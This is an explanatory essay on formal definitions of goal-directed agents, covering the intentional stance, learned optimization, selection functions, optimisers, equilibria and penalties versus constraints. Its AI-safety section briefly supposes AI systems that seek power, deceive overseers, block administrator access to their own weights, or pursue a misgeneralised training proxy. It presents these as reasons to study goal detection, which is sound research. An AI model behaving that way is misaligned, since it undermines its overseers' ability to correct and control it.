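# Defining goal-directed agents as functions from objectives to behaviour, and detecting them

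## What it means to call a system goal-directed

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour aims at some objective. People readily attribute goals to one another, and almost as readily to animals, companies and chess programs. It is much less clear what would make such an attribution true, and whether someone could find out by watching the system or taking it apart. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long had their own answers. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to give answers exact enough to compute with, mostly in the vocabulary of decision theory.

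### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and a block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. If it always moves towards the cheese, most people would say that it is trying to get the cheese.

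The mouse can go left or right, so its set of options, or menu, is X = {left, right}. Each option leads to an outcome in the set Y = {cheese, no cheese}. Which outcome it leads to depends on where the cheese is, so each position of the cheese gives a different function from options to outcomes. If the cheese is on the left, the function sends left to cheese and right to no cheese. X → Y denotes the set of all functions from X to Y. There are four here, including two in which the mouse's move makes no difference, because either both options lead to cheese or neither does.

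A utility function scores outcomes by how much the mouse wants them. MacDermott and colleagues give cheese a score of +1 and no cheese −1. Combining the function from options to outcomes with the utility function gives a single function from options to numbers. With the cheese on the left, this combined function gives +1 to going left and −1 to going right. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general form of this combination.

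The operation called argmax takes a function of this sort and returns the set of options with the highest score, here {left}. It returns a set because there can be ties. A mouse that gave cheese and no cheese the same score would get back the whole menu, {left, right}. What is unusual about argmax is its input. Most functions in school mathematics take in a number. This one takes in a whole function, and Hedges and colleagues write its type as

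argmax: (X → ℝ) → P(X)

where ℝ is the set of real numbers and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Anything that takes another function as its input is a higher-order function. (Relatives of argmax that return one option instead of a set go by the name of selection functions.) The notation matters because it separates two things that ordinary talk of goals runs together: the scores, which go in, and the choice, which comes out.

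A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse faces two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, so it has four deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given situation.

| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | goes left | goes right | +1 |
| Away from the cheese | goes right | goes left | −1 |
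| Always left | goes left | goes left | 0 |
| Always right | goes right | goes right | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. If finding cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, a mouse that always goes left and finds cheese half the time has an expected utility of 0. A randomised policy that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

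Somebody who sees the mouse go left once, towards cheese on the left, cannot tell the first policy from the third. More trials soon settle this, because the two policies differ whenever the cheese is on the right, and the chance that it is on the left ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. But even knowing the policy exactly leaves open whether the mouse moves *in order to* get the cheese, and the definitions disagree on that question.

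Preferences determine a utility function only up to scale and shift, so multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, gives a function that describes the same preferences. For the mouse, scores of 8 and −2 describe the same preferences as scores of +1 and −1. With more than two outcomes, changing the scores can change preferences between gambles even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose a whole block of cheese scores 1, a crumb 0.4 and nothing 0. A mouse offered either a certain crumb or an even chance of the block should take the chance, since its expected score of 0.5 is higher than 0.4. If the crumb scored 0.6 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the mouse should take the crumb. Doubling all three scores, or adding ten to each, never reverses a choice like this.

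The numbers are therefore not something the mouse collects. LessWrong's *utility function* page (LessWrong is an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place) gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The utility measures how strongly the agent pursues ice cream compared with the other things it pursues. The agent does not pursue ice cream to obtain a separate thing called utility.

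### The intentional stance

The most influential account of when to attribute a goal to a system comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses prediction as the test. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The first, the physical stance, applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. The second, the design stance, ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict its behaviour, and one must go back to the physics.

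The third strategy is the intentional stance, in which we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The mouse has just seen cheese on the left, so it ought to believe that the cheese is there. It is an animal, so it ought to want food. We can therefore predict that it will go left without examining its neurons.

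Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy, which is a stronger claim than that the strategy is useful. He accepts that it works at least a little even on clams, chess computers and the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it comes to "believe" that the room is warm enough.

That generosity seems to let in even inanimate objects, as Dennett points out with the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs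 and desires often gives predictions that no other practical method can, even when it doesn't narrow them to a single action. A typical chess position has a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of them.

Dennett thinks we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works once adopted is a matter of fact, so goals are not just a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle, without using the concepts of belief or desire. They could foresee every finger movement of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect.

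MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

### Looking at behaviour or looking inside

Dennett's behavioural test depends only on what a system does or would do, whatever its internal workings. Cognitive definitions depend on how the system produces its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) draws much the same distinction between behavioural approaches and what it calls mechanistic ones, which look for goals in a system's internal states.

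Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the cognitive definition that later writers most often start from. A system pursues a goal if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They argue that this is a fact about the algorithm the system runs, and that no pattern of inputs and outputs is enough to establish it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well but runs no search. Its designer did the searching, so in their terms the cap has a purpose but no goal.

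Definitions of goal-directedness can disagree about two mice that behave identically in the grid. One has an inborn reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese. The other imagines going left and going right, scores the two results and takes the better one. A purely behavioural definition applied to the grid must treat them alike, but on Hubinger and colleagues' definition only the second has a goal. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page calls the first mouse's condition implicit goal-directedness, in which a learned rule maps each state directly to an action and happens to bring the surroundings to a certain state, without any internal representation of that state as a goal.

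Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioural objective, which is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Under this definition, even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

Some cognitive accounts require more than search. One lists six abilities: understanding that one is part of the world and affects it, considering many possible plans, judging plans by their outcomes, giving weight to effects that are large or far off, acting as a unified whole to carry out a single plan, and revising the plan when circumstances change. A system can have each ability to a greater or lesser degree. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a limited ability to judge plans by their outcomes and little of the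 other five, while a calculator probably has none of the six.

Dennett thought that a system's internal organisation mattered. A bare thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. As it gains eyes that can pick out shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, there are fewer and fewer other roles it could fill. By that stage, he argues, the need for predictable behaviour severely constrains how the system can be organised inside.

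### Why AI safety researchers want a definition

Much of the recent work comes from people who worry about advanced AI, because several arguments about its risks assume that AI systems have goals. The best known is instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's ultimate goal, it will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run and acquiring resources, so systems with very different goals may all have reason to seek power. This argument applies only to systems that pursue fairly ambitious goals and plan how to reach them, which excludes a calculator.

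A second worry is that a system's behaviour in training may not show which objective it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door during training is red. Finding doors and finding red things earn the same reward, so observing the agent in these mazes would not reveal which it had learned to pursue. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently head for the wrong thing.

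Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse seeking cheese in its grid to a language model on a server with the goal of blocking administrator access to its own weights. The practical benefit of detecting goals is that people could notice one like this before it causes trouble. In the blog series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues add that a better understanding of agency might also help people design systems that do useful work, such as answering scientific questions, without being agents.

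### What a definition was expected to capture

In 2021 three researchers reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, from Dennett to the AI safety forums, and derived five tests for any proposed definition. They presented the tests as other writers' intuitions, which they did not necessarily share.

The first test restricts what can count as a goal. If any utility function can count, then every system is goal-directed, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Perhaps only simple functions should count, or perhaps goals are not utility functions at all and we should state them in terms of the system's own concepts. The second test, from Dennett, is that the more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation in terms of its goals should improve on a mechanical one, either by being more accurate or by taking less effort.

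Third, a goal-directed system should adapt when its surroundings change. For more than fifty years, psychologists and neuroscientists have distinguished flexible, goal-directed behaviour from habit, which takes less effort but is rigid, as with the mouse that always goes left.

The fourth test, that more goal-directed systems should look further ahead, appears only in the AI safety literature. By Dennett's standard, a mouse that plans only for its next mouthful can still be highly goal-directed. Safety researchers care about how far ahead a system looks because it has little reason to gather resources or deceive its overseers unless it considers long-term results.

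The fifth concerns competence, which the reviewers had to split into two parts. The first is how much of its goal a system could ever achieve. This should hardly matter beyond some minimum, since a weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does. The second is how efficiently the system moves towards the goal, which should matter because a mouse that wanders around the grid before reaching the cheese shows less sign of wanting it. The reviewers noted a possible exception in the quantilizer, a proposed design that picks at random from the top few per cent of its options instead of taking the best. It is less efficient by design, but may still achieve what it was built to do.

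One early commenter objected to this method and wanted to start with the standard arguments about AI risk and look for a definition of goal-directedness under which they make sense. If there was none, the commenter would conclude that the arguments are wrong. The reviewers answered that showing there is none looked extremely hard, and that it was better to pin down the cluster of ideas people already had and then see whether the arguments still held. The choice of method also affects the tests. For Dennett, explanation is the whole purpose, but another commenter, who wanted a definition for the sake of the risk arguments, doubted that those arguments needed explanation.

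## Defining an agent as a function from payoffs to choices

Argmax takes in a function from options to scores and returns the options that score highest. Garrabrant (2018), in *(A → B) → A*, called the expression in the title the type of agency and gave argmax as one instance. A is the set of actions and B is the set of results. A function of type A → B gives the result of each action, and something of type (A → B) → A takes in such a function and returns an action. Garrabrant introduced the short post as a rant that would contain errors, but more than thirty later posts and comments link to it.

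Garrabrant reads the arrows as causes, so that an action happens because of what it would lead to. The mouse goes left because going left leads to cheese, and it would have gone right if the cheese had been there instead. A stone that rolls down a hill may crush a flower, but it would have rolled the same way without the flower. An investor puts a dollar into a fund because a larger investment brings a larger payout. If the fund fixed the payout in advance, the investor would keep the dollar, but a standing order at the bank would go on paying in.

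Garrabrant also suggests, as more of a stretch, that gradient descent has roughly this type. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works out how small changes to the network's parameters would change its error, then makes a small change that reduces the error. One commenter added that natural selection looks much the same. Few people would call either process an agent in the everyday sense, so having this type may be necessary for being an agent, but it isn't sufficient.

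### Selection functions and quantifiers

Logicians and computer scientists had studied functions of this type before Garrabrant's post. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction*, treat them as one half of a pair. Write X for the menu and R for the set of possible payoffs, so that a task is a function from X to R. A selection function, of type (X → R) → X, takes a task and returns an option. A quantifier, of type (X → R) → R, takes a task and returns a payoff. A selection function ε belongs to a quantifier φ if, for every task p,

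φ(p) = p(ε(p))

The quantifier returns the payoff of the option that the selection function returns. Suppose the payoff is 0 for going left, 4 for staying put and 10 for going right. The quantifier max returns 10, and its selection function returns the option of going right.

The name "quantifier" comes from logic, where "everyone" and "someone" are quantifiers. Let X be the people in a pub, and let the task assign "true" to each person who is drinking and "false" to the others. "Everyone is drinking" is then a function from this task to true or false. A selection function for it has to return a person who is drinking exactly when everybody is. Such a person always exists, as long as the pub isn't empty. If somebody is not drinking, the function returns that person, and otherwise it returns anybody. Logicians call this surprising result the drinker paradox.

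Some quantifiers have no selection function. For example, the average of the payoffs 0, 4 and 10 is about 4.67, but no option has that payoff. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, give the example of someone who considers receiving a million dollars a good outcome when no available move leads to it. However, every selection function gives rise to a quantifier, because one can always look up the payoff of the option it returns.

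Escardó and Oliva use selection functions to solve games in which the players take turns. Suppose a mouse goes left or right, and an experimenter who wants it to eat as little as possible then opens or shuts a hatch. On the left, the mouse gets 10 crumbs if the hatch is open and none if it is shut. On the right, it gets 6 if the hatch is open and 4 if it is shut. The experimenter's selection function returns "shut" in both cases, so the mouse would get 0 crumbs on the left and 4 on the right. Applied to these two payoffs, the mouse's selection function returns "right", even though the largest possible payoff, 10 crumbs, is on the left.

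Working from the last move to the first in this way is called backward induction. Escardó and Oliva define a product of selection functions that carries it out. The product is itself a selection function, whose options are whole sequences of moves. They prove that if each player maximises their own payoff, the resulting play is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

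### Returning a set of options

To allow for ties, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, let selection functions return a set of options, as argmax does. The first part of *Game Theory without Argmax* (Nardo, 2023) gives the name "optimiser" to any function of type (X → R) → P(X), whether or not it maximises anything. The set contains the options that the agent might choose, with no indication of how likely each one is. (A planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, does give probabilities.)

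Suppose the mouse finds 0 crumbs if it goes left, 4 if it stays and 10 if it goes right. In another task, the amounts on the left and right are swapped. Four of Nardo's optimisers return the following sets.

| Optimiser | Options it returns | Payoffs 0, 4, 10 | Payoffs 10, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | those with the highest payoff | {right} | {left} |
| Satisficer anchored at "stay" | those that pay at least as much as staying | {stay, right} | {left, stay} |
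| Better-than-average chooser | those that pay more than the average option | {right} | {left} |
| Constant chooser | always right | {right} | {right} |

The satisficer comes from Herbert Simon, who thought it described people and institutions accurately. Its anchor might be a default, doing nothing, or an option a human has approved. The better-than-average chooser compares each payoff with the average, which is about 4.67 in both tasks if all three options count equally. Here it makes the same choices as the maximiser, but with payoffs of 0, 9 and 10 the average would be about 6.33 and the chooser would return {stay, right}.

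An optimiser can also apply different rules to different tasks. One of Nardo's examples is an agent that maximises if a payoff of at least 100 is available and satisfices otherwise. With "stay" as its anchor, this agent returns {stay, right} for payoffs of 0, 4 and 10 but only {right} for 0, 4 and 100. Another example is an agent that wants cheese when it is close to some and otherwise runs around aimlessly.

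Payoffs don't have to be numbers. Hedges and colleagues consider an agent that prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either. Their version of argmax returns every option whose outcome is not known to be worse than another available one, so it returns {A, C}. For example, a mouse that prefers cheese to a crust, but cannot compare either with a warm nest, might go for the cheese or the nest. An ordinary utility function cannot represent these preferences directly, because any two numbers can be compared.

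### What one choice reveals

Suppose an observer sees the mouse face payoffs of 0, 4 and 10 and go right. That choice is consistent with all four optimisers in the table. As in the grid, a single trial is not enough to tell them apart, whatever the task, because some constant chooser would make the same choice as the mouse. Swapping the payoffs separates the maximiser, which then goes left, from the mouse that always goes right.

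Even two tasks may not be enough to distinguish a mouse that follows a rule from one that never moves. Hedges and colleagues describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. A mouse that applied the same rule to crumbs would stay put in both tasks, as would a mouse that never moved.

If each of three options can pay 0, 4 or 10, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible tasks. A selection function picks one of the three options in each task, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible selection functions. Each time the observer sees the choice made in a new task, they can rule out two thirds of the remaining functions. Without further assumptions, they have to see the choices in all 27 tasks to identify the function. In practice, people guess much sooner because they expect a simple rule.

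An optimiser that returns larger sets is harder to refute. On Nardo's account, a choice outside the set refutes the model, while a choice inside the set is merely consistent with it. If the mouse stays where it is when the payoffs are 0, 4 and 10, it cannot be a maximiser, but it may be a satisficer. No observation could refute an optimiser that always returned the whole menu.

Nardo calls a chooser that makes the same choice whatever the task a rock, and uses it to model things that are not agents as a degenerate kind of agent. This makes the mathematics tidy, but it also means that you can't tell from the type alone whether a system is goal-directed. That depends on how its choice changes when the task changes.

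### Why the function loses information

An agent's choice cannot fully identify the task it faced. The mouse in the grid has two options and two possible payoffs, which makes four possible tasks. A selection function maps each task to one of the two options, so at least two tasks must lead to the same choice.

The argument works for any finite menu. With n options and m payoffs there are mⁿ tasks but only n choices, and mⁿ is larger than n whenever there are at least two payoffs. With three options and three payoffs, there are 27 tasks and three choices, so at least nine tasks must lead to the same choice. Garrabrant derives the general result, which also covers infinite menus, from Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of the argument Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

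An optimiser that returns a set of options has more possible outputs than one that returns a single option. Two options have four subsets: {left}, {right}, both and neither. If the optimiser returned exactly the options that lead to cheese, and the empty set when there was no cheese, it would give a different set for each of the four tasks, so no information about the task would be lost. With three possible payoffs there are nine tasks but still only four subsets, so some tasks must share a set and information is lost again. In any case, an observer who watches the mouse move sees only the option it takes, not the whole set.

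Agents differ in which payoffs they ignore. A maximiser treats payoffs of 0, 4 and 10 exactly as it treats 0, 4 and 5, since right is the best option in both. A better-than-average chooser is sensitive to more of the numbers, and a constant chooser ignores all of them. One commenter thought the theorem was close to useless, because everybody already knew that two different functions can have their maximum at the same place. That is a fair point about maximisers, but it doesn't cover these differences between agents.

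### The outcome aimed at and the outcome achieved

The mouse may be wrong about where the food is. Let f be the task as the mouse predicts it, t the task as it really is, and k the mouse's selection function. The mouse chooses k(f). It aims at f(k(f)), the outcome it predicts its choice will lead to, and the outcome it achieves is t(k(f)).

Suppose the mouse predicts payoffs of 0, 4 and 10, but somebody has moved the crumbs, and the real payoffs are 10, 4 and 0. A maximiser goes right, aims at 10 and gets 0. An observer who knew only the real positions of the crumbs would see the mouse pick the worst option and might conclude that it was trying to avoid food. If the mouse were a satisficer and stayed put, it would aim at 4 and get 4, and the observer could not tell that its other predictions were wrong.

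The type does not specify whether A → B is the agent's model or the world. One reader of Garrabrant took it to be the agent's model of its own actions, which it consults when it chooses. Another took it to be the actual causal structure, which an outsider sees the agent turn into actions. The two readings agree when the model is accurate, as it usually is for economists' idealised agents, which know the rules of the game they are playing. The readings differ for a mouse with mistaken beliefs, so anyone who wants to infer its selection function from its movements must first find out what it believes.

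Commenters on Garrabrant's post suggested two ways to use the gap between what an agent aims at and what it gets. One was to define a measure of similarity between outcomes and use it to compare the two. The other was to give the agent slightly inaccurate predictions and see how its choices respond.

### Choosing by consequences alone

The type allows an agent to care about more than payoffs. Nardo calls an optimiser consequentialist if it never distinguishes between options with the same payoff. For an optimiser ψ and a task u, this means that if u(x) = u(x′), then x is in ψ(u) exactly when x′ is. Hedges and colleagues had earlier called the same condition "closed". The maximiser, the satisficer and the better-than-average chooser all meet it, but the constant chooser does not, because it returns only {right} even when left, stay and right all have payoff 4.

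A less trivial exception is a judge who only wants to vote for the winner, whoever that is. Hedges and colleagues imagine this judge as one of three who choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, a variant of a beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described. If the other two split their votes, this judge's vote decides the result, so either vote satisfies the judge. If the other two both vote for A, voting for A and voting for B lead to the same payoff, "A wins", but only the vote for A satisfies the judge.

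Mathematically, the judge looks for a fixed point, an option that the task maps to itself. Describing such a judge with a utility function requires enlarging the payoffs to include how everybody voted, then ranking the results by hand. Hedges and colleagues see an advantage in taking the whole task as input, because a goal can then depend on how an outcome comes about.

This example also shows why an optimiser returns options rather than payoffs. Suppose all three judges want to back the winner, and the votes are A, A and B. A wins whichever way the third judge votes, so a test on payoffs detects no mistake. A test on options does, because that judge should have voted for A. All eight possible combinations of votes pass the test on payoffs, but only the two unanimous ones pass the test on options.

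Nardo, following Hedges and colleagues, calls an optimiser context-independent if the set of available payoffs determines which payoffs are acceptable. This condition is stricter than consequentialism. Maximisers meet it, but better-than-average choosers do not. For example, the mouse might have a fourth option, going back. If the payoffs for left, stay, right and back are 0, 4, 10 and 0, the average is 3.5 and staying is acceptable. If the payoff for going back is 10 instead, the average rises to 6 and staying is no longer acceptable, even though the set of available payoffs is still {0, 4, 10}.

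Nardo points out that whether an agent counts as consequentialist depends on what the payoff includes. If each payoff also records which option led to it, then no two options have the same payoff, and every optimiser is trivially consequentialist. The definition is therefore informative only once we have decided which consequences to track.

### Combining two agents

When two agents act at once, the result of each one's action depends on what the other does. Each agent's choice therefore helps determine the other's task, so the two functions form a loop. Garrabrant argued that this loop makes sense only if the functions lose information.

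That loss of information does not guarantee that the loop settles. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players are maximisers, and both lose information in the way the counting argument requires, but whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side.

The second part of *Game Theory without Argmax* (Nardo, 2023) defines a Nash equilibrium for any two optimisers as a pair of options in which each player's option belongs to the set that their optimiser returns, given the other player's choice. If both players are maximisers, this is the usual definition. The definition does not require the players to have beliefs about each other. An economist might explain why their choices fit together by appealing to rationality, a biologist to natural selection, and a machine-learning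 engineer to training.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Two maximisers both defect. If a satisficer whose anchor is cooperation replaces one of them, the remaining maximiser still defects. The satisficer then gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and both are at least as good as its anchor, so it may choose either. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

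The function that takes a game and returns all its equilibria is an optimiser. It chooses among pairs of options, one from each agent, and its task is the whole game. One can therefore treat two agents as one larger agent and combine it with a third. But the larger agent need not share its members' properties. In the prisoner's dilemma it picks mutual defection, although both members prefer mutual cooperation, so it does not maximise their payoffs. In Matching Pennies it returns the empty set, even though each member on its own always has a best option.

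The larger agent may not even be consequentialist. In Nardo's example, Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and each child has a cookie. If Angelica is awake while Tommy sleeps, she takes both cookies. If Tommy is awake while Angelica sleeps, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. Otherwise each child keeps one cookie. The table lists the payoffs in cookies, with Angelica's first, and trouble counts as 0 for both.

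| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| **Angelica awake** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Angelica asleep** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both children are awake, neither gains by changing. Each child's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 by falling asleep, Angelica's because of the mayhem and Tommy's because he would lose his cookie. If both are asleep, Angelica would gain by waking up, since she would have 2 cookies instead of 1. The two combinations with only one child awake are not equilibria either, because the sleeping child would do better to wake up.

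So the pair, taken as one agent, returns "both awake" and rejects "both asleep", although each child gets one cookie either way. The pair is therefore not consequentialist, even though Angelica and Tommy are both maximisers and every maximiser is consequentialist. This result depends on counting only cookies. If the payoffs also included who had slept, the two combinations would have different payoffs and the definition would not apply.

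Nardo also speculates about how the same functions might represent different theories of rational choice, by changing the meaning of the task and keeping the optimiser the same. Suppose the two prisoners are exact copies who are bound to choose alike. In causal decision theory, the task gives the payoff that each choice would cause. The other prisoner's choice is held fixed, so a maximiser defects. In evidential decision theory, the task gives the payoff that each choice is evidence for. Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, so its payoff is 2, while the payoff for defecting is 1, and the same maximiser cooperates.

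### Objections

An early objection to Garrabrant's proposal was that no single recipe gives a function of this type for every A and B. Suppose there are no actions and no results, so that A and B are both the empty set. There is exactly one function from the empty set to itself, so the agent has an input and must return an action, but there are no actions to return.

Nardo replies that an optimiser returns a set, and the empty set is a valid answer when the menu is empty. Escardó and Oliva use selection functions that return a single option, and point out that a quantifier can have a selection function only if the menu is not empty. Either reply is enough for the mathematics, and an agent with no options is of little interest.

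A more useful consequence of the objection is that one cannot define an agent in general and add preferences afterwards. As another commenter noticed, a recipe given no information about A or B except one available action could only return that action every time, which would make it a constant chooser. To do anything else, it needs some information about the results, such as which are better. Where those preferences belong in the function and what happens when somebody restricts the menu are separate problems.

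A more serious objection is that the extra generality adds little. One reader of Nardo's series argued that utility maximisers with suitable utility functions could already produce most of the supposedly new behaviours, and had not yet seen a question about AI safety that required anything more.

How far this is true depends on what the utility function takes as input. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine does not maximise any fixed function of price. Ordering the 20 dollar wine from a list with wines at 10, 20 and 30 dollars would mean that 20 scores higher than 30, but ordering the 30 dollar wine from a list with wines at 20, 30 and 40 dollars would mean that 30 scores higher than 20. If the utility function can depend on the whole list, it can give 1 to the second most expensive wine and 0 to the rest. The same method works for any optimiser that always returns at least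 one option. A utility function that gives 1 to the options the optimiser would return in that task, and 0 to the others, is maximised by exactly the options it returns.

Hedges and colleagues accept that one can redefine the diner's preferences this way, but reply that the two descriptions predict the same order while attributing it to different causes. Calling the diner a maximiser commits us to a rational choice, while using a selection function leaves open whether the order comes from habit or from careful reasoning about something else.

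When a commenter called the result about combining optimisers trivial, Nardo agreed that the mathematics is trivial but replied that it gives a reason to choose this definition. If agents were defined as utility functions, two agents in equilibrium would not in general form another agent. This is a good reason for theorists, who want results about single agents to carry over to groups. But it does not show that any system behaves in a way that no utility function could describe. The scoring trick shows that a utility function can describe the behaviour of any system that always has an option it would choose.

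However, this utility function doesn't help predict what the diner will order. To score the wines on a new list, one must already know that the diner orders the second most expensive. Dennett made the same complaint about treating a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is.

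## Why such a function can confuse what an agent can do with what it wants

The utility function that reproduces the diner's order puts everything about the diner into the task, so the agent only has to pick the option with the highest number. Ordinary utility functions do the same to a lesser degree.

### One score from two sources

With the cheese on the left, going left scores +1 partly because it leads to cheese, which is a fact about the grid, and partly because the mouse wants cheese. Call the function from options to outcomes f and the utility function v. The task that goes into argmax is the composite of the two, v∘f:

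(v∘f)(x) = v(f(x))

Neither f nor v goes in separately, so different pairs can produce the same task.

| | Left leads to | Right leads to | Utility of cheese | Utility of no cheese | Score of left | Score of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that likes cheese | cheese | no cheese | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Mouse that dislikes cheese | no cheese | cheese | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Argmax returns {left} for both mice. Any other function of the same type must also return the same result for both, because its input is the same. With more outcomes, more pairs produce the same scores. If the outcomes are shuffled and the utilities are shuffled to match, every option keeps its score. Three outcomes can be shuffled in six ways, so if some option leads to each of them, at least six pairs produce every set of scores.

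Suppose instead that both moves score −1. The cheese might be behind glass, so that neither move leads to it. Or it might be where it was before, but the mouse values it no more than an empty corner. The task is identical whether the mouse can't get the cheese or doesn't want it.

An observer who can see the grid has an easier time, because when the cheese is on the left for both mice in the table, one goes left and the other goes right. It is harder for someone who has only the scores, or who has worked them out from behaviour without knowing where the mouse thinks each move leads.

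It can also be hard to separate f from v. Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest might enjoy the largest slice of cheese if the host hands it over, but be too embarrassed to reach for it. If the outcome is just "the guest eats the largest slice", no utility function on outcomes can represent this preference. As with the judge who wants to vote for the winner, the outcome would have to include how it came about.

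### Forbidden options

The task also includes the menu, which is the list of options that have scores. Suppose the mouse finds 0 crumbs on the left, 4 if it stays and 10 on the right, and the experimenter rules out going right. We can model this by taking "right" off the menu, or by leaving it on with a terrible payoff, such as −1,000. The second method is often more convenient, because the function that represents the mouse expects three options. But it wrongly describes the mouse as able to go right and wanting to avoid it.

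The fiction is harmless for a maximiser, which returns {stay} either way. Any payoff below 4 would have worked as well as −1,000. Nardo also allows −∞ as a payoff, so that a single payoff works in every task. Nardo says that an optimiser "detests" a payoff if it chooses an option with that payoff only when it has to, and a maximiser detests −∞.

Removing the forbidden options after the maximiser has chosen is a different operation, which Nardo calls filtering. In this example, the maximiser picks "right", the filter removes it, and no option remains. Nardo applies the same distinction to supervision, where one agent decides what another may do. A supervisor who can only veto a maximiser's choice may leave it with nothing to do, but one who limits the options beforehand gets the best permitted option.

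Machine-learning engineers often subtract points in proportion to some unwanted quantity, but even for a maximiser, this kind of penalty can fail to have the same effect as a limit. Suppose that going left, staying and going right earn the mouse 0, 4 and 10 points and make 0, 5 and 10 units of noise. If the limit is 5 units, the best permitted option is to stay. If the mouse instead loses c points for each unit of noise, the three options score 0, 4 − 5c and 10 − 10c. Staying beats going left only if c is below 0.8 and beats going right only if c is above 1.2, so no value of c makes the mouse stay.

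Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for the smooth problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x under a limit. The solution lies between the endpoints, but penalising sin x at any fixed rate moves x to 0 or π/2. They also object that such penalties turn requirements into trade-offs. When a developer lowers the rate, the requirement is relaxed, but the change can look like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for genuine preferences, or to methods that penalise only violations of a limit.

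Another problem is that an agent learning by trial and error must incur a penalty before it can learn to avoid it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking, which removes invalid actions from the agent's options, with giving those actions a negative reward. Masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, but the negative reward did not, and agents trained with it sometimes struggled to find even their first real reward.

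With other optimisers, the terrible payoff can give the wrong answer. A commenter on Nardo's post imagined a teacher who picks every pupil with a score above the average. Alice has 5, Bob has 4, and the teacher ignores Charlie. The average is 4.5, so the teacher should pick only Alice. But if Charlie is included with a score of 0, the average falls to 3 and the teacher picks Bob as well.

Giving Charlie a lower score doesn't help. If his score is −1,000, the average is about −330 and Bob still gets in. Any score from 3 to 4.5 would give the right answer, but that range depends on Alice's and Bob's scores, so no single score for Charlie works in every task. A score in that range would also be a strange way to describe a pupil whom the teacher refuses to consider.

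A penalty may not stop a satisficer from choosing an option if that option is its anchor. Suppose the anchor is staying, and the experimenter forbids staying by scoring it at −1,000. Every option is now at least as good as the anchor, including the anchor itself, so the mouse may still stay. A penalty also won't stop a mouse that always goes right, because it ignores payoffs, but a wall would stop it.

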